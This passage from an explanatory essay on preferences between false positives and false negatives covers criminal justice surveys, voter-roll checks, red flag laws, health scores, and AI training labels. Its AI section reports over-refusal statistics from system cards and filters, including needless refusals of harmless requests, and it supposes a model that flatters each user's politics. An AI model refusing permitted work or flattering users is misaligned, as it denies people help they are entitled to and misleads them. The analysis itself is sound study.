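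The nine-point difference between the parties is in the expected direction but too small to help predict a person's answer. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans answered as Cato's respondents did, someone who guessed that all 200 were more worried about imprisoning the innocent would be right 119 times. Someone who guessed that the Democrats were more worried about imprisoning the innocent and the Republicans about freeing the guilty would be right only 109 times.

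Republicans differed more from each other than from Democrats. Among Donald Trump's early supporters, 48% thought imprisoning the innocent was worse than freeing the guilty, compared with 65% of Ted Cruz's supporters, who were close to the Democratic figure. Education also mattered more than party. Among people with a high school degree, 43% thought freeing the guilty was worse, compared with 27% of those with a postgraduate degree.

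A longer series comes from the General Social Survey's *verdict* question, which interviewers have asked national samples of Americans since 1985. It presents the same two errors as Cato's question but without numbers. The percentages below come from the survey's unweighted counts.

| Year | Convicting the innocent is worse, among those who chose | Could not choose, among those asked |
|---|---|---|
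| 1985 | 75% | 16% |
| 1990 | 74% | 20% |
| 1996 | 73% | 15% |
| 2006 | 71% | 3% |
| 2016 | 78% | 4% |

*Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice* (Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt, 2017) compared surveys conducted in several countries between 1985 and 2006 and concluded that the public was increasingly rejecting Blackstone's principle. The American figures slipped over those years, but the 2016 figure is the highest of the five.

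Xiong and colleagues point out that excluding people who cannot choose makes the majority look larger. In Britain in 2006, 51% of respondents thought convicting the innocent was worse, 29% thought freeing the guilty was worse, and 18% could not choose. Researchers who left out the undecided reported a majority of 64%. In China in 2005, the two answers were almost tied, at 44% and 42%.

### When people can call the errors equal

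Neither Cato nor the General Social Survey let people answer that the two errors are equally bad. Garrett and Mitchell (2023) added that option in *Error Aversions and Due Process*. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that 63% of more than 12,000 Americans chose it, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. *Aversion to Error*, Bastian's summary of an earlier draft, gives 57%. At least half of respondents still called the errors equally bad when the researchers named a crime, whether rape or misdemeanor drunk driving.

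Little more than a third of the public, then, has a preference between the errors that politics could explain. Mock trials suggest that most people who call the errors equally bad mean it, though some may choose that answer because it is easy. They were more likely to convict than people who thought convicting the innocent was worse. In one study where everyone saw the same evidence, the conviction rate was 58% among people who most wanted to avoid acquitting the guilty and 25% among those who most wanted to avoid convicting the innocent.

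A preference between the errors works like the threshold on a risk score. Suppose a juror thinks that convicting an innocent person is *k* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. To do the least expected harm, the juror should convict only if the probability of guilt is above

k / (k + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold for convicting is 50%. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one raises the threshold to 91%. Someone who thinks convicting the innocent is twice as bad as acquitting the guilty would answer Cato's question the same way as Blackstone, but would convict at 67%.

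The threshold can also vary with the crime. Xiong and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which 256 students said how many guilty people they would release to spare one innocent person. The median was under 10 for murder and over 40 for embezzlement. By the formula, these students would convict an accused murderer on weaker evidence than an accused embezzler, presumably because they feared a freed murderer more.

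### Party and ideology

Ideology predicts people's answers somewhat better than party does. *Racialized Religion and Judicial Injustice* (Perry and Whitehead, 2021) combined four rounds of the General Social Survey, with 3,785 respondents, and compared people of similar age, religion and region. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that freeing the guilty was worse than convicting the innocent. Independents were also more likely than Democrats to say this, but Perry and Whitehead mention no such difference for Republicans. They also cite Givati's earlier analysis of the 2006 round, which found that strength of Republican affiliation did not predict the answer.

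Among Americans who took the Bible literally, white respondents were about twice as likely as Black respondents to say that freeing the guilty was worse than convicting the innocent. Among those who did not take it literally, there was no significant racial difference. Perry and Whitehead attribute this pattern to a mixture of religious authoritarianism and a sense of racial threat, but they did not measure racial threat directly.

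Some psychological experiments give the political claim more support. Conservatives were more bothered than liberals when a guilty person escaped, and liberals were more bothered when someone accused an innocent person. Views on social issues, but not economic ones, accounted for the difference. But when the guilty person was clearly dangerous, liberals were as bothered by the escape as conservatives were.

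Liberals and conservatives can also disagree about one error but not the other. *Public Support for the Punishment of Police Use of Force Errors* reports three experiments on police mistakes. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to want to punish an officer who shot an unarmed suspect. Few people in either group wanted to punish an officer who failed to shoot an armed suspect, even if the suspect then hurt someone.

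### Voter rolls

The parties are much further apart on voting. In 2021, Marist pollsters working for NPR and PBS asked whether people were more concerned with ensuring that everyone who wants to vote can do so or that no one ineligible votes. More than four in five Democrats chose access, while about seven in ten Republicans chose preventing ineligible votes. The gap was more than 50 points, compared with nine points on Cato's question about prisoners.

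The political scientist Jennifer Victor describes the same division in terms of two statistical errors. Victor says Republicans fear false positives, in which officials treat ineligible people as eligible, and Democrats fear false negatives, in which officials treat eligible people as ineligible. The terms switch for a check meant to detect noncitizens. Flagging a citizen, the error Democrats fear, is then a false positive, and missing a noncitizen, the error Republicans fear, is a false negative.

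Officials now run such checks through the federal SAVE program, which compares voter rolls with government citizenship records. PolitiFact reported in February 2026 that SAVE had processed more than 59 million voter queries and that federal officials had referred about 10,000 people, or roughly 0.02%, for further investigation. Texas checked more than 18 million registered voters in 2025 and flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), counties confirmed that some of the flagged voters were citizens. Hundreds of those flagged had registered through a state agency that requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies. The state later told counties to reinstate some of the voters immediately.

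These mistakes often begin as errors in the record. An immigrant's Social Security file may still list him as a noncitizen after he becomes a citizen. ProPublica's *A Federal Tool to Check Voter Citizenship Keeps Making Mistakes*, an investigation with The Texas Tribune, found that the Department of Homeland Security had corrected its results for at least five states.

The number of flags doesn't show whether SAVE more often flags citizens or misses noncitizens. Suppose 1,800 of Texas's 18 million registered voters are noncitizens, and SAVE catches all of them but also flags one citizen in 20,000. It will flag about 2,700 people, close to the real figure, and a third of them will be citizens. But if there are 3,600 noncitizens and SAVE catches only half, it will flag the same number of people and leave the other 1,800 noncitizens on the rolls.

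On noncitizen voting, the two sides do seem to hold the beliefs about records that the political claim predicts. According to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, said checks of 47.5 million records had found several thousand noncitizens. She speculated that the true number could be six figures or higher, which would mean the checks miss most of them. Voting experts replied that noncitizen voting in federal elections is extremely rare and that SAVE's known errors could keep eligible people from voting. The department declined to say whether the noncitizens it had counted were confirmed or only suspected.

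Even on voting, people who fear opposite errors can support the same rule. Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 95% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats favored requiring voters to show photo ID. Many Democrats who care most about access evidently do not expect an ID check to turn away many eligible people.

### Guns and children

The parties swap their usual positions on red flag orders, which let a court temporarily take guns from someone whom police, and in many states relatives, consider dangerous. Most states with these laws have Democratic legislatures, and supporters fear that nobody will stop a dangerous person before a shooting or a suicide. Many Republicans fear that a court will disarm a harmless person on the word of an angry former partner, and Texas banned the orders in 2025. Civil liberties groups raise the same concern about harmless people when they oppose jailing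 people based on a forecast.

Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2017) studied 762 gun removals in Connecticut and estimated that the law prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 orders. That ratio resembles one from the 1970s debate over preventive confinement, when critics thought it unacceptable to hold eight harmless people for each violent one. A liberal can accept the ratio for guns and reject the one for confinement without contradiction, because losing a gun for a year is a smaller harm than losing one's freedom. Someone who considers gun ownership a basic right, or who needs a weapon for protection, will see a mistaken removal as a much greater harm.

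On the same day in November 2025, Maine's voters approved a red flag law and rejected a measure that would have required photo identification and restricted absentee voting. They accepted a higher risk of wrongly disarming people but not of wrongly turning voters away. Both results fit the Democratic Party's positions, although the totals do not show how any individual voted.

The parties divide less consistently than that contrast implies. After the school shooting in Parkland in 2018, Florida's Republican governor signed a red flag law, and Trump said officials should take the guns first and deal with due process afterward. That year the American Civil Liberties Union of Rhode Island objected to a red flag bill there, partly because it relied on speculation about what people might do.

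People on both the left and the right disagree among themselves about child-welfare screening. Since 2016, staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The score estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. Removal is a proxy label for serious harm, and it can be wrong in either direction. Undiscovered abuse doesn't lead to removal, and a family can lose a child for reasons that have more to do with poverty than with danger.

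Civil liberties groups have mostly feared wrongful investigation and removal. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the score, used alone, would have sent investigators to about two-thirds of the Black children reported to the hotline and about half of the other children. Conservatives who defend parental rights share this fear. In 2023 Texas, which has a Republican legislature, stopped accepting most anonymous reports of abuse, and advocates for poor families in New York campaigned for a similar rule.

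People who worry most about missed abuse also come from both sides. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor with a background in civil rights work, and Naomi Schaefer Riley, a fellow at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, have both argued that agencies leave too many children in dangerous homes. They focus on the child as the victim of a mistake, while parental-rights and civil liberties groups focus on the family that the state investigates.

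### Patients whose needs the records missed

When a flag brings help, people who object to racial bias want more flags. The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), which studied a commercial score used to select patients for additional care. Like the score in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' medical example, it predicted patients' costs instead of their health need.

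Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The hospital automatically considered patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

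To estimate how many patients the program missed, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined cost with health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

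The critics here feared missed cases and wanted the hospital to look for need that the old label had hidden. In the dispute over COMPAS, critics with the same concern about race wanted fewer Black defendants above the threshold. Their goal was consistent even though they opposed different errors, because being flagged got a patient help from a nurse but could send a defendant to jail.

Rude (2024) found that the public also treats punishments and rewards differently. For policies that punish people, participants thought it more important to fix wrongful convictions than to prevent them. For policies that give people something, they thought it more important to prevent false positives, such as welfare fraud, and to fix false negatives, such as wrongly denied benefits. In both settings, they most wanted to fix mistakes that hurt people who deserved better.

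### What best explains the pattern

People's general attitudes to authority cannot explain why the error they fear switches when the government's target changes. Many conservatives who want the police to catch more offenders also want courts to take fewer guns and caseworkers to investigate fewer parents. If general attitudes determined which error people feared, liberals would distrust a judge who removes guns as much as a judge who sets bail. These attitudes probably do contribute to the small, steady difference in the conviction surveys. Cato found that people who thought freeing the guilty was worse were about 15 to 30 points more likely to support police searches and stops without a warrant.

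People's ideas about who is likely to suffer from a mistake explain the switches much better. Someone who pictures a naturalized citizen wrongly flagged as an ineligible voter will fear a different error from someone who pictures an election decided by ineligible votes. The same goes for picturing the gun owner rather than the victim of a shooting, or the parent rather than the child. These ideas also explain why the general question about convictions produces such a small gap. The question doesn't describe the accused, the crime or the victim, and many people can imagine themselves or their families as either the accused or the victim.

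The evidence on race is more mixed than this explanation suggests. Perry and Whitehead estimated that white Americans had almost twice the odds of otherwise similar Black Americans of saying that freeing the guilty is worse. In Cato's survey, though, 60% of Black respondents and 61% of white respondents said that imprisoning the innocent was worse. One possible reason is that Black Americans face a higher risk of both wrongful conviction and violent crime. Garrett and Mitchell found that people who called the errors equal tended to be more afraid of both becoming a crime victim and being falsely accused, whatever their party.

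People's answers also depend on whether the error would affect them personally. The psychologist Nicholas Scurich asked 568 people which error was worse, and 85% chose wrongful conviction. According to the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015), more than a quarter of his participants changed their preference when the error would affect them personally. That shift is larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans in Cato's survey. Givati's *Preferences for Criminal Justice Error Types* (2019) likewise finds that gender, race and concern about crime affect people's answers, as their personal stakes would predict, but that education and ideology do too.

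People may also learn from their profession which error to avoid. In a study that Xiong and colleagues describe, students rated their agreement with Blackstone's ratio from 1 to 5. First-year criminal justice students averaged 2.95 and third-years 3.58, while the averages for students in other subjects were 2.91 and 3.03. Each year's students were different people, so some of the increase may reflect who stayed in the program. The historical evidence also suggests that profession matters. Parole officials explained why violations were often harmless, and public defenders endorsed risk scores that could get their clients out of jail. Child-welfare caseworkers, like parole boards, have an incentive to avoid the error that makes the news, which for caseworkers is closing the case of a child who later dies.

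Overall, perceived victims and personal stakes explain the survey evidence better than a general political fear of one error does. Politics matters mostly because it influences whom people think of as the victim, which is why the political gap is very large for errors about voters and small for errors about unnamed defendants. This explanation can become circular, because a researcher who knows which error someone fears can always find a sympathetic victim to explain it. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask people whom they expect to suffer before asking which error is worse.

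### Testing fears about labels directly

Most of these surveys concern wrong decisions, such as wrong verdicts, rather than wrong labels. The two can overlap when a developer trains a risk tool on convictions, because every wrongful conviction becomes a false record and every wrongful acquittal becomes a missed case. But a person can think that convicting the innocent is much worse than freeing the guilty and still believe that criminal records omit most crime, which is close to von Hirsch's position. Asking which error is worse doesn't measure how often people think each one happens.

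People who agree on the numbers can also disagree about what they mean. New York City police found no wrongdoing in 88% of more than two million street stops. Cato notes that the New York Civil Liberties Union treated this as proof that the stops had gone too far, while a writer for the conservative website Breitbart used the same figures to argue that the program was working.

Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) came closest to testing views about proxies. In three experiments with 2,492 participants, they asked about proxy crimes, which are acts the law bans because they are a sign of another offense, such as possessing burglary tools. A ban on these tools can punish a locksmith and miss a burglar who climbs through an open window. The researchers varied how many innocent people a ban would catch and how many guilty people it would miss. Support for a ban depended mainly on the number of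 innocent people caught and much less on the number of guilty people missed. Participants' stated views on the purpose of punishment made no difference.

This suggests that many people overlook missed cases unless someone draws attention to them. But a ban punishes people directly, whereas a label error affects them through a score calculated later. Researchers could test views of label error directly by describing the 1,000 parolees, 230 of whom have failures on file, and asking respondents how many of the 1,000 had really committed a new crime and how many of the 230 had not. They could then give everyone the same true figures and ask whether they would rather spend a fixed budget on finding hidden offenders or on removing false records. Comparing the answers by party would show whether politics affects beliefs about detection, the weight people give to each error, or both.

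The researchers should also randomly assign people to versions with different subjects, such as parolees, voters, gun owners, parents, patients, or the posts and questions in disputes over content moderation and AI refusals. Some versions should make the flag a penalty and others an offer of help. If a general political fear drives people's choices, conservatives should choose to search for missed cases in every version and liberals should choose to remove false records. If the choices depend more on whom people see as the victims, the same person's choice should change with the subject and with whether the flag brings a penalty or help.

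## Disputes over the labels that train AI systems, 2019 to 2026

AI developers commission their labels, whereas a parole board in the 1920s worked with whatever its officers had written down. Developers decide who judges a model's answers, what the judges look for, and how many must object before an answer counts as bad. Critics have disputed all of these choices, and some of the disputes are about whether a correct label exists.

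### How ratings become an objective

A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, or sees a single answer and marks it as harmful or harmless. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments. Finally, the chatbot answers many new requests. The reward model scores these answers, most of which no person reads, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

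The target is an answer that is helpful, harmless or fair. The proxy label is the reward model's predicted rating. It can be wrong because the rater misjudged an answer or because the reward model mispredicted the rater's judgment.

The usual reward model gives each answer a score *s*, and treats the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If 70% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.85 above B. The gap is the same whether the other 30% were careless or had a serious objection. Training then pushes the chatbot toward A, and if it pushes hard enough, the chatbot gives A almost every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point, which weakens this effect but doesn't always prevent it.

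Raters' politics can affect the scores too. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI acknowledges that people giving feedback tend to prefer answers that match their own political views. A developer can rely less on raters by writing down the behavior it wants. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for answers that fit a list of traits, including that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. But someone still has to write the list, and a person or a model has to judge which answers fit it.

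### Three raters and three rules

Suppose three raters judge an item independently, and each has a 30% chance of objecting to it. If the developer labels an item harmful after a single objection, this one will get that label 65.7% of the time. The figure is 21.6% if a majority must object, and 2.7% if all three must.

The rule also determines which label error is more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and each rater objects to 80% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones.

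| Rule for labeling an answer harmful | Missed cases, out of 100 harmful answers | False records, out of 900 harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 1 | 244 |
| Two of three must object | 10 | 25 |
| All three must object | 49 | 1 |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. A developer who worries mainly about harmful answers has reason to choose the first rule, and one who worries mainly about needless restrictions has reason to choose the last. Majority voting produces the fewest errors here, but that is a reason to choose it only for someone who thinks the two kinds of error are equally bad.

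These figures also assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Raters with similar backgrounds tend to object to the same things, and if they always agreed, all three rules would give the same result. Hiring more of them would then make the developer more confident without correcting their shared mistakes. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found that collecting more labels can make a model more biased when the labels are biased.

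Li and colleagues define label bias as a label that matches the truth more often for one group than for another. They note that nobody can detect it from the data alone, because it depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Under their definition, labels can count as unbiased even when the kind of error differs between groups. Suppose raters wrongly flag 100 of 1,000 posts by one group and overlook 100 harmful posts among 1,000 by another. The labels are right 90% of the time for both groups, but one group loses harmless posts while the other keeps harmful ones.

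### Toxic language

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied collections of tweets that developers use to train automatic moderation. Raters had marked tweets in African American English as offensive or hateful more often than other tweets. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to classify tweets in African American English as offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this research. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labeled tweets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

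A difference in rates does not prove that the labels are wrong, since the tweets could differ in content as well as dialect. Sap and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which raters were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when told that it was probably in African American English. The tweets had not changed, so many of the original labels probably reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. This dispute is about the label, since people who agree that moderators should remove abuse can still object that raters have mistaken ordinary speech for abuse.

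Raters also disagree along political lines. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who were more conservative, or who held more racist beliefs, tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black posts and more in posts written in African American English. A general fear of missing abuse or of censorship would have moved both ratings in the same direction, so raters' views of the speaker and the target explain this pattern better.

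The choice of raters therefore affects whose posts are removed. *Annotators with Attitudes* also reports that scores from PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, matched the ratings of some of these groups better than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes another study, in which a widely used scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

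Even if labels were accurate, people would still disagree along political lines about what to remove. In a 2023 study, Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed people false political headlines. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to say that a platform should remove it, and more than twice as likely to consider removal censorship. Some may have disputed the threshold, thinking that a falsehood must be more harmful before a platform removes it, while others may have disputed the target, thinking that platforms should not police falsehood at all.

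This also reverses the usual positions on crime, where conservatives are more likely to complain that the authorities are too lenient. The reversal fits the survey evidence that people fear different errors depending on whom they expect those errors to hurt.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A chatbot can err by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, and developers now publish rates for both errors. For its *System Card* (September 2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the model on harmful and harmless requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. It ran the tests with and without its consumer app's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

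| | Harmful requests that the answer helped with | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, consumer app | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5, consumer app | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5, no system prompt | 3.33% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5, consumer app | 0.80% | 1.54% |

For each model, the system prompt worked like a lower threshold for refusing, reducing harmful answers but increasing needless refusals. The trade-off looks very favorable for Fable 5.1, whose rate of harmful answers fell by almost five points while its rate of needless refusals rose by a third of a point.

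The system prompt looks less favorable when harmful requests are rare. Suppose people send a million requests on sensitive subjects and 1% of them are harmful. At the rates in Anthropic's tests, the system prompt would prevent about 490 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or seven for each harmful answer prevented. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the ratio would be about 70 to one. Anthropic's test requests are not a sample of ordinary use, so the real ratios could be quite different. A needless refusal usually harms someone far less than needless confinement does. A high ratio may be reasonable if the harmful answer would help someone make a weapon, and unreasonable if it would only be rude.

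Critics can disagree about that ratio while accepting every figure in the table. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier model, argues that the test of harmful requests had become too easy to be informative, because the model passed 99.78% of it. The commentary calls needless refusals "the real test" and criticizes their rise from 0.05% to 0.23% between two models, though it considers the new rate acceptable. Someone who fears a single catastrophic answer would care more about the 0.22% of harmful requests that the model failed.

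Reducing one of the two errors does not always increase the other. In the consumer app, Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that its model handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer legitimate ones. Critics with opposite fears could welcome such an improvement, although they would still disagree about where to set the threshold.

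Some of the dispute is about whether the labels are correct. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to make injecting safer. The graders deliberately used a strict standard, so they failed many answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. A doctor who works with people who use drugs might consider such an answer helpful. If so, some of the answers in the 5.33% were mislabeled, and training against them would teach the model to withhold useful advice. Illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without the system prompt.

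Published refusal rates can also leave out much of what users experience. Anthropic ran these tests without the separate filters it applies in its products, which block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. It reported that the previous model, Fable 5, refused less than 1% of harmless requests. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on one benchmark of long assignments. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Both sets of results can be right, because Anthropic tested the model alone and the outside evaluators tested it with the filters. An older model answered some of the blocked requests instead.

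Anthropic knowingly accepted false positives from its filters. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that visible filters are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time. It reports that Fable 5.1's filters make fewer such mistakes.

Developers can also set different thresholds for different people. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, which reintroduces a prediction about a person. If OpenAI flags a biologist by mistake, the model may refuse requests it would accept from a colleague, and the refusals will look correct to anyone who trusts the flag.

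### Political bias and the "woke AI" order

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that a model not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives three examples of bias that require very different evidence.

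In one case, an image model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, an error anyone can check against the historical record. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A tester can check this by sending both requests and comparing the results. In a third, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would find that answer absurd, but calling it biased depends on a moral judgment that can't be checked against any record.

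The order also treats the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. If someone asks a model why Black and white Americans differ in average wealth, a conservative reader may see an answer that mentions systemic racism as ideological, while a liberal reader may see an answer that omits it as a distortion of history. Each can cite the truth-seeking principle. More careful raters would not resolve the disagreement, because the readers disagree about what the model should do.

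The rules that followed mostly did not define a biased answer. The White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), that required agencies to obtain basic documents from vendors and to let staff report answers that broke the principles. Agencies could also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics, but OMB did not require a particular test or set a passing score. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

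Staff reports of a model's slant are a proxy label, with the errors common to such labels. Employees may never notice a slant they share, so it goes unreported, and they may report an accurate answer because they dislike it, which creates a false record.

Contractors objected more as the duty became stricter. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the principles. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* reports that the June draft dropped this qualification and required contractors to ensure compliance. An association representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others replied that the standards were vague and that models cannot be perfectly accurate because their answers are probabilistic.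 A company that could lose a contract has good reason to want a definition it can test. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting in August. The agency issued its clause around the end of September, and the Pentagon followed with its own guidance in October, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

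### How developers define a biased answer

OpenAI was one of two developers that had already published definitions of political bias. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for five faults in a single answer: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when the user did not ask for that, and refusing a political question without good reason. The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political angles, and a model graded each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models.

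Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for Democratic health policy paired with a request to argue for Republican health policy. A model counts as even-handed if both answers are helpful and similar in depth and evidence. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. In Anthropic's 2026 test without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%.

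A model that flattered every user could score differently under these definitions. If it gave liberal users passionate liberal answers and conservative users equally passionate conservative ones, it could do very well on Anthropic's main score, even-handedness, because the answers would match. OpenAI's graders would mark both answers down for amplifying the user's politics. Anthropic separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views, which would help reveal the flattery.

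Neither measure shows which way a model leans when someone asks it a direct question. The Washington Post tested chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues, according to the Taiwanese news report *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (商傳媒, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning ones. A model with these results could still write equally good essays for both sides on request.

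The Post's result is reasonable evidence of a lean, but a one-sided answer can be accurate. If the evidence on an issue strongly favors one side, giving both sides equal space would violate the truth-seeking principle. Anyone counting the errors among the left-leaning answers would have to decide which of the 29 issues have a factual answer, and conservatives and liberals would probably disagree about that too.

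OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 100 is political, nearly 1% of the political answers could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

### Where the comparison with parole fails

A paroled man either burgled a house or did not, even if nobody ever finds out. The true rate *p* in the formula for recorded failures therefore has a meaning, and better evidence about detection can bring an estimate closer to it. Political bias may have no such rate. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias." If critics cannot agree on which answers are biased, they cannot calculate what share of biased answers a grader catches, and they have no true rate to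 estimate with the correction that works for HIV tests.

In OpenAI's test, even the reference answers that the company wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias. Either the answers were slightly biased or the grader wrongly found bias in them. Deciding between these explanations would require another standard, which critics could also dispute.

Agreement among graders does not show that their grades are correct. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. If each pair of answers had a correct grade and people erred independently, 85% agreement would mean that each person was right about 92% of the time. But people could also agree that often because they share a political outlook and make the same mistakes, or even if no correct grade exists. Two models could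 likewise agree more often because they were trained on similar ratings. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that the two models still apply the standard differently, with Claude putting more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two answers have comparable substance and presentation.

The comparison fits other labels better. Whether instructions for making a poison would work is a question of fact, even if testing them would be dangerous. Whether a model refused one request in a pair and granted the other is also a question of fact. A toxicity label is only partly a question of fact, because people can check whether a rater understood the dialect but may still disagree about how much offense is too much.

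Whether a man had failed on parole was never entirely a question of fact either. Sampson's Wisconsin study ranked city and country men differently depending on how it defined failure, and more investigation could not have shown which definition was right. Disputes over political bias most resemble the cases of men whom Wisconsin sent back to prison for drinking, because everyone could agree on what such a man had done and still disagree about whether he had failed.

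## Whether opposed critics can agree on an AI objective

Suppose one critic thinks that a content moderation system removes too many harmless posts, and another thinks that it leaves up too many abusive ones. There is an argument that they could improve the system together, even if they agree on little else. Both accept that the target is whether a post was abusive, and that a label, such as a moderator's past decision to remove the post, is not the same thing. Each can therefore support better measurement without conceding that the labels err in the direction the other fears, just as two people who disagree about whether a bathroom scale reads too high or too low can agree to test it with a known weight.

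The National Research Council's panel on criminal careers, whose members largely agreed on the evidence despite their varied politics, is an encouraging precedent.

An audit could work the same way. Suppose moderators have labeled 1,000 of 10,000 posts abusive. Auditors recheck a random 500 of those and find that 100 were harmless, which implies about 200 false records in all. They also recheck a random 500 of the other 9,000 posts and find 20 abusive ones, which implies about 360 missed cases. The corrected estimate is 1,000 − 200 + 360, or 1,160 abusive posts.

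The count could only have fallen if the auditors had checked only the posts labeled abusive, and could only have risen if they had checked only the others. A critic who chooses which posts to recheck therefore knows in advance which way the correction will go. The two critics could accept random samples from both groups before either knows the result.

### What the argument leaves out

The audit works only if both critics trust the auditors to recognize abuse. Without a trusted check, any correction depends on assumed values for the detection rate *d* and the false-record rate *f*, which the critics dispute. In the parole example, 230 recorded failures among 1,000 men are consistent with a true reoffending rate of 14% or 77%, depending on the values assumed for *d* and *f*, so two people can both demand "more accurate labels" while expecting corrections in opposite directions.

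Critics who support an audit also risk getting a result they dislike. PATTERN, the risk score used in federal prisons, had measured errors that included both overestimates and underestimates, so an accurate correction would have given every group of critics something to dislike. A critic who suspects that the current errors help their side has a reason to want them left uncorrected.

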